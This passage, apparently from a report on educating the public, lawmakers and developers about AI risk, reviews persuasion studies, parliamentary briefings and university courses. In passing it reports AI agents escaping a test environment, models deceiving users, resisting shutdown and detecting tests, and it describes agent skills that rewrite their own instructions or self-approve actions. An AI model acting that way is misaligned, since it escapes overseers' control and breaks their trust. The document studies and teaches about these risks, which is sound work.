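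Alexander's results also make the pattern at Harvard less convincing. About 1,000 of his readers had only "a little familiarity" with AI risk, and their concern rose by 0.8 points, which was not clearly different from the average of 0.5. The figure for near-newcomers at Harvard comes from 15 people. Newcomers may be somewhat easier to persuade, but the evidence is too weak to plan a campaign around.

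A more recent experiment tested the common advice that teachers and journalists shouldn't describe AI in human terms. Emily Bender, for example, objects to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a chatbot perceives things. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or neutral wording. For example, some people read that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read a set of articles about catastrophic risks, which the researchers called the Doomsday packet.

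The human-like wording had little or no effect on people's views, including on whether humans could lose control of AI. The Doomsday packet had a substantial effect, and its readers also started to describe chatbots in more human terms. So in a single sitting, the claims in a text matter far more than whether it describes a model as "thinking". Hou and colleagues point out that hearing human-like wording for years could still have an effect.

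For most topics, the researchers used different but comparable questions before and after the reading to guard against demand effects. They also set a reading test and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine answers right. The test checked whether people had followed the text, but it didn't measure how much they learned, because nobody took it beforehand. The researchers excluded 38 of the 200 people who read the neutral text about language models but only 3 of the 100 who read the Doomsday packet, so the remaining groups may differ in more than what they read.

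| Study | Participants | Comparison group | Later follow-up | Knowledge | Demand effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a Harvard talk | None | None | Not measured | Anonymous answers, same questions twice |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 American and Dutch adults | None | None | Not measured | Same questions twice |
| Wilson | 100 Americans | Only readers of his other texts | None | Not measured | People judged their own change |
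| Alexander | More than 3,000 blog readers | Placebo essay | After one month | Not measured | Half had no earlier question |
| Hou and colleagues | 815 Americans | Readers of other texts | None | Reading test afterwards | Different questions for most topics |

### Vivid stories and sober advice

Advice on how to present AI risk is contradictory. Roman Yampolskiy's 2021 paper passes on six practices from *A Survey on AI Risk Communication Strategies*, which Ben Garfinkel, Allan Dafoe and Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote in 2016:

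1. Guide the audience's thinking with questions, such as what they expect human-level AI to do, but stress that the subject is technical.
2. Mention credible people who have spoken about the risk, such as Stephen Hawking or Bill Gates.
3. Refer to earlier technological risks and revolutions, such as nuclear energy.
4. Avoid science fiction, unless it would engage the audience enough to outweigh the damage to the field's credibility.
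5. Avoid disaster scenarios that are too vivid or too grave.
6. Don't speak only in abstractions, although they can make a speaker sound credible.

Yampolskiy adds that most ways of communicating AI risk are effective and cites Alexander's experiment as evidence, but this overstates the result. Alexander tested four essays, not the six practices, mostly on people who already knew the subject, and couldn't show that any essay worked better than the others.

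The advice about famous names is also hard to judge from the Observatory's surveys. One reader of its results thought a CNN clip had done especially well because Hawking appeared in it. Another credited the smooth delivery of a different speaker, James Barrat. To find out, someone would have to show people the clip with and without Hawking.

A later honours thesis seems to contradict the fifth practice. In it, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a harm from AI, such as deepfakes or biased facial recognition. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the harm. All the stories raised concern, but those with a victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The difference between the versions is more trustworthy than the overall rise in concern, because readers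 of both had much the same reason to please the researchers.

Evidence can support both pieces of advice because they serve different goals. Garfinkel and his co-authors cared about whether audiences took the field and its researchers seriously, while the thesis measured concern. A story can frighten readers and also make them suspect that the storyteller is exaggerating.

A story can be vivid without describing a grave disaster. For example, a story about police arresting a man because of a faulty face match is vivid, and it would also satisfy the sixth practice. Some of the conflict remains, because the most compelling story in the thesis was about the victim of a hypothetical attack with a nerve agent that an AI had designed.

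Making a risk feel closer may not change what people want done about it. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants worked with an AI to write a personal scenario about a distant policy risk. One experiment was about science funding and the other about protecting satellites from cyberattacks. In both, writing a scenario made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's scenario did, by almost 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Attitudes to policy changed less consistently, by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. For science funding, the advantage over writing about an unrelated topic could have been due to chance.

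The researchers also found that specific details made the scenarios vivid but also "contestable". In a class on AI risk, a student who doesn't believe one step in a story about a rogue AI may think she has refuted the whole argument.

Even a believable story can mislead. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* warns that people overestimate how often something happens when an example comes easily to mind, so a teacher who tells the story of the faulty face match should also say how common such arrests are, or admit that nobody has counted them.

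### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

A *Nature* editorial also objected that extinction warnings distract from present harms, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes the objection.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about extinction, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, except for a control group that saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

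The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had seen the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with so many tests some differences will appear by chance. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was small, went the other way and could easily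 have been due to chance.

These experiments had a proper control group and are the best evidence on the objection. Demand effects are also less of a threat here than in most studies. Someone who sees five headlines about extinction can guess that the researchers expect her to fear it more, but she has less reason to adjust her answers about biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi didn't measure knowledge or follow up with participants, so their experiments don't show what months of such headlines would do.

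They also tested the objection only as it applies to individuals' concerns. A person can worry about extinction and deepfakes at the same time, but committee time, newspaper space and research funding are limited. If a parliamentary committee uses its morning to discuss superintelligence, it has less time for hiring software. Critics who say that extinction crowds out other subjects in those places need different evidence, such as records of what committees discussed before and after a prominent warning.

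### The case for everyday harms

Some people who fear catastrophe would also rather talk to the public about other things. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make this case in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, on behalf of the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI risk. They argue that people avoid reminders of their own death and underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI improving itself faster and faster feels unrealistic. People also engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives, so Trippenbach and colleagues would begin with jobs and children.

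A survey in October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall.

This method forces a ranking, so one theme has to come last even if all 18 messages would persuade people. It measures which messages people prefer, and the researchers didn't check what anybody believed or did afterwards. In their focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political question, and often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. The most popular theme may therefore do little for a campaign that wants people to write to legislators.

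Trippenbach and colleagues also rely on evidence that online searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low. They published in November 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in and the public alarm that followed, so this part of their case may be out of date.

Their evidence is more useful for deciding where a lesson should start. They surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried that their children might form a romantic relationship with an AI. People with these worries will probably come to a class about them, and neither camp would object to teaching it.

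A teacher should be more careful with the paper's advice about stories. The paper discusses the suicide of Adam Raine, a minor who had been talking to a chatbot, and notes that a case this memorable can make people think such deaths are more common than they are. It still recommends vivid stories of present harm, even when the harm is rare, because they make AI a more prominent public issue. A campaigner might accept that trade-off, but a teacher who leaves parents with a false idea of how common such deaths are has misinformed them.

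The strategy also raises a question of honesty. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will build support for policies against AI risk in general, including the most extreme risks. A mother who joins a campaign to protect her daughter from chatbots hasn't necessarily agreed to limits on superintelligence research. She may well support those limits once somebody explains the connection, but the organizers should explain it before counting her as a supporter.

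### Whether it makes people give up

Another worry is that talking about extinction makes people fatalistic. If a lesson convinces people that AI will probably kill them and that they can't do anything about it, they may stop caring about policy or stop listening. Critics of climate campaigns have long raised a similar concern about constant news of disaster.

Trippenbach and colleagues give this worry some theoretical support. Research on reminders of death suggests that people respond by defending what they already believe and dismissing the message, which would predict denial more than despair. That prediction also fits poorly with the results of the Doomsday packet, which changed its readers' views substantially, though those readers were paid to finish it, unlike someone scrolling on a phone.

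The other studies offer only hints about whether people became fatalistic, and most suggest they did not. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose slightly at Harvard, from 93% to 96%. Most of Wilson's readers said they had become more supportive of regulation, and the Observatory found wide support for government regulation among people whose awareness had risen. However, people who have privately given up may still say in a survey that they support regulation.

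One of Alexander's readers went through his data and found four people who looked like fatalists. They gave the highest possible score to the chance that human-level AI would arrive this century, that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile, and that it would defeat humanity, yet they rated their own concern at 1 or 2 out of 10. Another reader suggested that, because one question asked what would happen if nobody made a particular effort at prevention, these four may have trusted that somebody would. Either way, four people out of more than 3,000 is very few, though readers who enjoy long essays about existential risk may be less prone to despair than most.

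Teachers can reduce the danger without waiting for better data. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* notes that people react badly to fear and want personal control, and it advises communicators to find out what their audience can do. A vaccination campaign fails if people can't afford the vaccine. A lesson on loss of control that ends with human extinction likewise leaves a retired nurse with nothing to do. The teacher could end instead with an open public consultation on AI testing. The nurse could then write in to support stricter tests, or to say that the danger is exaggerated and the money should go to hospitals. A month later, a researcher could compare how many people in that class had sent a response with how many had in a class that never heard about extinction.

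## Teaching lawmakers and officials

If a retired nurse writes to a public consultation on AI testing, the official who reads her letter and the legislator who may later vote on a stricter rule both need to know more than she does. She can be worried about AI without studying it further, but the legislator has to ask which risks a particular bill would reduce, how strong the evidence for those risks is, and how to vote when experts disagree.

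Legislators are better prepared to vote on a bill if they can work out which AI risks it would reduce than if they can recite the median estimate of extinction. One example is the "kill switch" bill that two members of the US House, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced after the Hugging Face break-in. It would require developers of highly capable models to keep the technical means to shut them down, and would let the government order a shutdown, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), a Korean news report. A switch would help against a dangerous agent running on its developer's own computers, unless the agent could tamper with it, as in the example of the used car. It would do little about a copy that criminals had stolen, and nothing for junior writers who lose work.

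Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said that Congress should take the risk seriously if there is even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior species and endangering people. Someone who accepts this doesn't need to resolve expert disagreement over whether the true figure is 3% or 16%. But Kennedy's threshold isn't enough to decide which bill to support, because a bill can be expensive and still not reduce the risk.

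### The Commons Library's briefing

British MPs can get a neutral introduction from the House of Commons Library, whose researchers write for members of every party. The Library's *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) defines the subject, describes the risks and explains what the government has done. In her online summary, Rough writes that there are "ongoing disagreements" about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

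She also explains a disagreement about method. Technical approaches try to make a model reliable and secure before release, while a "sociotechnical" approach examines the setting in which people use it. An MP who understands this difference can see why one witness wants better tests of models and another wants to inspect the hospitals that use them. Rough covers bias, cybercrime and biological weapons before superintelligence, which she calls hypothetical. She reports debates about whether anyone could build or control it.

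All this is fair, but the summary doesn't help an MP weigh the two sides. It doesn't name any sceptics, give any survey figures or explain what evidence would settle the question. Rough links the claim that superintelligence could threaten humanity to a *Guardian* article about Anthropic researchers, and the talk of slowing down to Dario Amodei's essay. She gives no link for doubts about whether superintelligence is possible. An MP who follows the links on extinction will mostly read the views of people who work at one AI company. A link to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay would fix this.

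The summary is more useful on the law. Labour promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced them. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used that power by October. An MP could work out from this that Britain has no specific law against the kind of test that went wrong at OpenAI.

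Neutral researchers sometimes brief lawmakers on questions that others have chosen. The House of Lords Library prepared a briefing for a debate on how ministers will keep advanced AI "safe and controllable", given a warning from the head of MI5 about systems that might evade human control. A peer put loss of control on the agenda, so that is what peers meet to discuss, however balanced the briefing is.

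### A report that both camps helped to write

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* goes much deeper. Yoshua Bengio led it, and the British government's science department published it. Its many contributors include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI and now warns about AI, but also Narayanan and Kapoor. A legislator therefore can't dismiss it as the work of one camp. However, Narayanan may not agree with every sentence, and Bengio is a proponent.

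The contributors summarise published research and leave the choice of policy to governments. They deal with disputed claims mainly by saying how strong the evidence for each risk is. On loss of control, they report that experts disagree about how likely it is, and don't average the opinions into a single number. That is more honest, but it doesn't show ministers how many experts hold each view.

The report also describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. Instead of asking which expert is right, legislators can more usefully ask how burdensome a rule would be if the danger turns out to be small, and how easily they could repeal it. A duty to report serious incidents would impose little burden and be easy to repeal. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be hard to repeal, though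 its supporters would answer that extinction is irreversible.

An annual report also goes out of date quickly, because the field changes within months. The contributors finished writing before the Hugging Face break-in, so officials who read the report should check what has happened since.

### Three days at Stanford

Most members of Congress rely on their staff to read such documents. Since 2022, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has run a summer boot camp for congressional aides. LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* (2024) lists 27 aides in 2024, including 13 from each party, compared with 32 in 2023 and 24 in 2022.

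The latest boot camp took place on 10–12 August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 15 numbered sessions, on subjects including data, chips, health care, schools, robotics, energy, national security and the law. One session is on the governance of AI, and another, late on the last afternoon, is on AI agents. No session title mentions misuse, loss of control or extinction.

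The session on "mitigating risk" is about driverless cars and autonomous aircraft. One of its speakers, Mykel Kochenderfer, worked on systems that stop planes from colliding. Aviation is a good subject for people who write rules because its regulators have to decide how much risk is acceptable, but a collision-avoidance system doesn't try to escape the environment it is tested in. The session's description is almost identical to the one from 2025, and the booklet prints the previous year's date above Monday's sessions. The speakers may well have discussed the break-in, but the organisers didn't rewrite the course around it.

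The 2025 camp also had an introductory session on how AI works and a three-hour simulation in which aides had to handle AI in a national security crisis. Neither is on the 2026 agenda. Both would have helped. Aides probably learn more from practising a decision under pressure than from listening to a panel about it.

Industry speakers had the best slots at the camp. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips for advanced AI, spoke at the second night's dinner on "U.S.-led Innovation", and John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, had the closing session. The speakers also included critics of the industry, such as Rob Reich, co-author of a book on where big technology companies went wrong, and Deborah Raji, who studies how to hold AI developers accountable. But the agenda had no session for people who want to stop the most advanced research.

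Stanford paid for the aides' travel in 2025, at a cost of about $1,700 for one House aide, according to Stanford HAI's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025). Such forms don't show who gave the university the money. An earlier camp got most of its funding from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity, according to Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, which summarises a press report. Russell Wald, who then ran HAI's policy work, said that his division took no corporate money. HAI as a whole has corporate members, though, and in a brochure it offers them joint research with faculty on "their biggest R&D challenges". The division's rule guards against a sponsor dictating the syllabus, but it wouldn't stop organisers from inviting the people they already work with.

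### ControlAI in Westminster

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent superintelligence, is unusually open about how it teaches politicians. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 first briefings that García Martínez gave between September 2024 and February 2026. She met the parliamentarian in person at 126 of them and only staff at the other 14. MPs made up 42% of the sample and members of the House of Lords 35%. The rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

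García Martínez asked lawmakers to support a statement. It opens by citing Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads who want to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls for binding regulation. It doesn't mention experts who disagree. She also writes that nobody can develop superintelligence safely, which is one of the main points in dispute.

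Her briefings are therefore advocacy, and she calls them that. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn from them that when a model deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to. But both camps accept this point, and it matters for legislation because a rule ordering developers to remove the offending code would achieve nothing.

She advises briefers to say how certain they are, admit when a question is outside their expertise and give every party the same message, all of which a sceptic could do too. She also learned to bring up practical steps early, after one parliamentarian interrupted to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." ControlAI answers with its own proposals, whereas a neutral briefer would offer several options, including doing nothing.

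By May 2026 the statement had 125 signatures, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author. They disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that ControlAI commented on their draft. They rate the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics. About 48.5% of politicians who hadn't already backed the statement signed it after a meeting. Neither number measures how much anyone learned. Some peers could have signed because a friend had, and García Martínez reports that recruiting became easier after the first 40 or 50 names, when supporters began to introduce her to colleagues. A peer could also understand the whole argument and still refuse to sign because she thinks Britain can't regulate American companies.

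### September 2026 in Washington

The most prominent briefing in the United States was a private session on 16 September. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported beforehand that Senator Bernie Sanders had invited members of both parties to meet Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Almost everyone who came was a Democrat, and Kennedy was the only Republican.

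Hinton said Congress had "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set up safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He told reporters that AI was now designing better AI and called the break-in a "little Chernobyl". The comparison is vivid but strained, since the break-in killed nobody. His deadline is a forecast, and legislators would need to know its assumptions about how fast AI can improve itself before planning around it.

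It is hard to judge what the session taught, because outsiders have only what participants told journalists. As HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) points out, it was a briefing and not a hearing, so nobody testified under oath and there is no transcript. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that people had a last few minutes to gain meaningful control of AI agents. She had clearly grasped Hinton's urgency, but she probably had not heard the case against it, because none of the three announced speakers was a sceptic.

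Company heads also spoke up that month, Sam Altman at the UN Security Council and Amodei in his call for a slowdown. They agreed on the danger but not on the remedy, so a senator who heard only that both wanted regulation would have missed their disagreement. According to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026), OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that those talks would let the industry police itself.

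### Whether events taught more than courses

The warnings from inside Anthropic drew a quicker response. After Jacob Coxon's resignation post, Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, wrote that he and his colleagues "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Reuters reported, in a story CNA carried on 10 September, that the reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings and included members who seldom say much about AI. Democrats led the reaction, with Senator Mark Kelly writing that Washington "needs to wake up" and Richard Blumenthal sending OpenAI questions about its agents. Fewer Republicans responded, but Josh Hawley also wrote to OpenAI, Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session, and Ted Cruz mentioned a bill on catastrophic risks.

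Only a week earlier, Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) had described politicians as focused on other matters, although the break-in had been public for more than a month. The Senate was in recess until 14 September, which explains some of the silence. But the senators reacted to Coxon during that recess, so a researcher's resignation seems to have moved them more than the break-in had.

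It isn't obvious what lawmakers learned from Coxon, whose main message was that the people who build AI are frightened of it. This is useful evidence of what insiders believe, but a sceptic can fairly ask why they believe it. The letters from Hawley and Blumenthal are a better sign of learning, because both senators asked about specific things that OpenAI's agents had done.

The events did not bring agreement either. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) reports that President Trump largely brushed the concerns aside and said that the United States must not fall behind China. When Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his kill-switch bill without a vote, his fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, had told Reuters in July that he had been working on AI legislation "for quite a while", so some of the activity in September had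 started earlier.

Courses may have had effects that nobody has recorded. For example, an aide who learned about AI agents at Stanford in 2025 could have drafted a sharper letter in 2026. The only evidence on this is that Lieu, Moran and Luna, the House members most prominent in these reports, had nobody on the House list for the 2025 camp. That evidence is thin, because they may have sent aides in other years and most of the work on a bill happens in committees.

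No published study appears to measure what legislators or officials learned from any of these channels. Organisers count attendance, campaigners count signatures, and journalists count statements. Stanford could measure learning with little extra effort if more aides apply than it can take. It could choose among the qualified applicants by lot, then six months later give all of them, admitted or not, the text of the kill-switch bill and ask which risks it would reduce and which it would not affect. With about 30 places a year, the organisers would need to combine several years of results to be confident of any difference between the two groups.

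### Who should do the teaching

Critics of the industry say that companies use education to shape the rules they will have to follow. LegiStorm's *Privately financed travel increasingly focused on AI* (2024) found that 24 privately funded trips for congressional staff listed AI as a purpose in 2022, about 80 in 2023 and 89 in part of 2024. Shaw's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (June 2026) reported that an industry non-profit had flown a dozen aides to Austin, where they met Google, Nvidia and other companies that want Congress to override state laws on AI. Another group that pays for trips is full of lobbyists for companies such as OpenAI, according to Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026). Sludge's *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* (2025) notes that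 organisers of such trips seldom put watchdog groups on the agenda.

Britain has a similar imbalance in access to ministers. lgonza and a co-author counted 314 meetings about AI at the science department in ministers' published diaries from late 2024 to the end of 2025, with nearly nine participants from industry for every one from outside it. ControlAI had no meetings there. But the diaries make ControlAI look like more of an underdog than it was, because the group concentrated on MPs and peers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose.

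Other critics say that donors who fear catastrophe pay for experts to work inside government, where they steer officials' attention towards distant dangers. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports one such charge. Ben Buchanan, who took leave from Georgetown University to advise the Biden White House on AI, replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to bring in AI experts.

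Defenders of both kinds of teaching say that governments need people who understand the technology, and that most such people work for AI companies or for organisations whose funders have a view on AI, so excluding them all would leave few teachers. When five AI companies supplied about 35% of the money for a fellowship that placed scientists in congressional offices, the scientific society that ran it said the companies had no say in who was chosen or where the fellows worked. That answers the charge that companies pick the teachers, but not the worry that fellows will go easy on a company they hope to work for later.

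Counting ties can also exaggerate the problem. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* found that 15 of 22 academics at a congressman's round table on AI had links to big technology companies. But that figure includes anyone at an organisation that had received money from such a company or its executives, and by its own account some of the 15 had criticised the industry.

The clearest evidence of influence concerns ControlAI, partly because it publishes so much about its work. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill ControlAI wrote to prevent superintelligence. Sobel also drafted an amendment with ControlAI's help that would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. In December 2025, the MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety thanked members of PauseAI, which wants to halt the most advanced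 research, and urged all MPs to read its briefing (Parallel Parliament, 2025). None of this has changed the law, and bills like Sobel's very rarely do. The evidence about companies mostly concerns access. Shaw shows that aides working on a federal bill met the companies it would affect, but doesn't show that they changed any clause afterwards. Researchers could look for such changes by comparing drafts from before and after a trip.

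Legislators can learn from people with a stake in the issue if they find out who is paying them and insist on also hearing from someone who disagrees. Public hearings make both easier. When Roman Yampolskiy gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee member introduced him by quoting Stephen Hawking on machines that redesign themselves. Anyone can see from the transcript that the session began with one side's most famous name. If Sanders had held his briefing in public and invited Narayanan as well as Hinton, Kennedy could have asked them both whether his kill switch would have stopped OpenAI's agents in July.

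## Teaching the people who build AI

Even when legislators vote for stricter testing, engineers design the tests. Senators could only write letters after the Hugging Face break-in, but the people who set up OpenAI's closed environment in July 2026 were in a position to prevent it.

### A duty to know

The argument that developers have a special duty to learn about AI risk starts from the premise that anyone who builds a system that could seriously harm other people should be able to show that it is safe. They can't do this without knowing how the system might fail. Ordinary engineering standards are less demanding than the lasting proof of safety that Roman Yampolskiy wants. But even under those standards, an engineer who has never heard of metal fatigue shouldn't sign off a bridge, however solid it looks, because she wouldn't know where to look for cracks.

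The argument is less convincing for individuals than for companies. A company can divide the work, so an engineer who makes a chatbot's images load faster doesn't need to understand how a model might deceive its testers, as long as somebody with the power to delay the release does. But an engineer who connects an agent to the company's email has made a safety decision, and she won't ask a specialist for advice unless she realises it. Every developer therefore needs to know enough to notice such decisions, and the people who run tests and approve releases need to know much more.

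Sceptics can accept all of this and still want the syllabus to cover bias, security and reliability instead of a hypothetical takeover. Health care provides good material for such a syllabus. *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI* (Giancotti, Santucci and colleagues, 2026) takes no position on takeover, but it describes an algorithm that guided the care of millions of American patients. The algorithm's designers used the cost of each patient's past care as a measure of illness. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and the algorithm underestimated their needs. Investigators found the error by asking where the data came from and what it measured.

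Regulators and hospital buyers see a system only after developers have built it. Giancotti and colleagues argue that education comes earlier and influences which questions developers think to ask.

Proponents would happily teach the same case, because cost was a poor stand-in for illness, much as points were a poor stand-in for finishing the race in the boat game. The two syllabuses differ more over systems that change their behaviour when tested. A developer who has learned only to check data, security and accuracy will trust a good test result, yet models can increasingly detect tests. This is a reliability problem today, even for someone who thinks a takeover is impossible. A compulsory lesson on extinction for every engineer is harder to justify, but people who build the most capable models should at least know the argument and the best replies to it.

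### What universities require

In the largest survey of American AI degrees, *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.* (2026), Muzny, Ithier and colleagues searched the websites of 569 universities and colleges, which together produced 86% of the country's computer science graduates in 2023. By April 2026 they had found 73 AI majors (a student's main subject) and 89 AI minors (a smaller, secondary subject). The number of majors had risen by 11 since the end of January.

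They could analyse the requirements of 66 majors and 87 minors. An AI ethics course was compulsory in 25 of the majors (37.9%) and 21 of the minors (24.1%). By comparison, 92% of the majors required a general AI course and 77% required one on machine learning. The low figure for minors is less surprising given that most have only one compulsory course, usually a general introduction to AI.

These figures show that a student can easily earn a degree in AI without taking a course on its ethics. They are almost no help in judging how much safety is taught, because Muzny and colleagues sorted courses under labels such as robotics, deep learning and "Responsible/Ethical AI", with no separate label for safety or alignment. A compulsory course on alignment could be in the ethics category or among the miscellaneous courses. The figures also leave out electives and any safety material taught within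 other courses, such as three weeks on how models fail in a machine learning course.

Some universities teach AI safety. Harvard, for example, ran a graduate course in autumn 2025 taught by Boaz Barak, who also works at OpenAI. But the map doesn't show how many students take such courses.

In *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026) examined whether teachers connect social harms to the technology that causes them. They have studied six courses in depth so far, including Fairness in Machine Learning and Human-Centered AI. All six covered harms such as bias, surveillance, misinformation and lost jobs. Courses with more technical depth often explained better how a harm arises but paid less attention to governance and communication. Courses that concentrated on criticism often discussed a harm at length without fully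 explaining its mechanism. Courses built around cases or projects, where students had to address both the system and the harm in the same assignment, connected harms to the technology best.

Zare and colleagues included a course only if it dealt with social impacts "such as bias, fairness, privacy, or governance", so all six were bound to cover some social harm, and they don't show that AI courses generally do. Loss of control is not among the harms Zare and colleagues list. That doesn't show that universities neglect it, because they didn't select courses for it, and three of the six came from a single degree programme.

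Their point about mechanisms does matter for safety teaching. A student may be able to say that an agent might "escape" without knowing which permission would let it, just as they might talk about "bias" without being able to find it in a dataset.

Giancotti and colleagues found that gap in health AI when they examined the advertised content of 36 American programmes between April and July 2026. Ethics appeared in 29 of them (80.6%), though a single public mention of privacy or regulation was enough to count. Only eight programmes (22.2%), none of them among the seven master's degrees, taught where clinical data comes from or what its limits are. Of the 29 that included ethics, 22 left out the origins of data. A student could therefore finish many of these programmes without learning to ask the question that exposed the cost-based algorithm.

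Advertisements are weak evidence of what happens in class. Giancotti and colleagues argue that the true gaps are probably larger, because programmes exaggerate fashionable topics in their marketing. However, they counted a programme as lacking a topic whenever its website didn't mention it, which would make the gaps look too large. Two of the few courses that passed their test are at MIT, where two of the researchers work. In one, students work alongside intensive care doctors to find out how the numbers in a medical record got there.

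### Whether ethics classes change later work

Universities that add an ethics or safety course presumably hope that graduates will build AI differently. There is very little evidence that graduates do. Giancotti and colleagues cite a review of 12 publications that all recommended teaching AI ethics, but note that evidence on how to teach it is still scarce.

Studies usually measure only what students say about themselves. Horton and colleagues (2022) compared computer science courses with and without ethics modules at the University of Toronto. Students who had the modules reported more interest in ethics and more confidence in dealing with it. This is encouraging, but students who feel more confident may still release biased models after they graduate.

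McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether a code of ethics changes the decisions software developers make. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each with an ethical choice, and told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing. Those participants chose no differently from the rest. This suggests that a company shouldn't expect much from circulating a list of principles. It doesn't show that courses fail, because taking a course involves much more than reading a code.

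Nobody seems to have followed students into their jobs to see whether a safety course changed what they built. This would be difficult, since an employer's rules and deadlines probably affect an engineer's work more than a course she took as a student. An easier test would be to send former students a realistic but flawed design a year later and see who spots the flaw.

### Deciding what an agent may do

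In *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026) describe an activity that comes closer to the work developers do. In spring 2026 they ran it at the University of Washington Tacoma in two cybersecurity courses, one with 12 undergraduates and the other with 10 graduate students. The activity took two sessions of 60 to 90 minutes.

A "skill" is an add-on that a user installs to extend an AI agent. It contains instructions in plain English, some settings, and sometimes a small script. Students in security courses learn to read code, but a skill can combine harmless code with dangerous instructions. For example, the script might only list files that nobody has updated for a year, while the instructions tell the agent to delete any file that "looks unused". The agent decides which files look unused, and may decide differently each time. The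 permission a skill gives the agent also lasts until the user removes the skill, whereas a request to a chatbot ends when the task is done.

Wen and colleagues therefore treat installing a skill as a decision about what to authorise. They wrote three example skills that would be useful to a student, each with a harmless script.

| Skill | What it offers | What the user would authorise | A safer version |
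| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rubric reminder | Remembers what an assignment requires | The agent adds text to its own instructions, which can change how it behaves later | Save the reminders in a separate file |
| Approval shortcut | Stops asking for permission during routine tidying | The agent treats related actions as approved, and decides for itself what is related | List every action it may take without asking |
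| Background reminder | Keeps track of unfinished coursework | The agent keeps running and reading notes after the student has stopped work | Make it optional and give it an end date |

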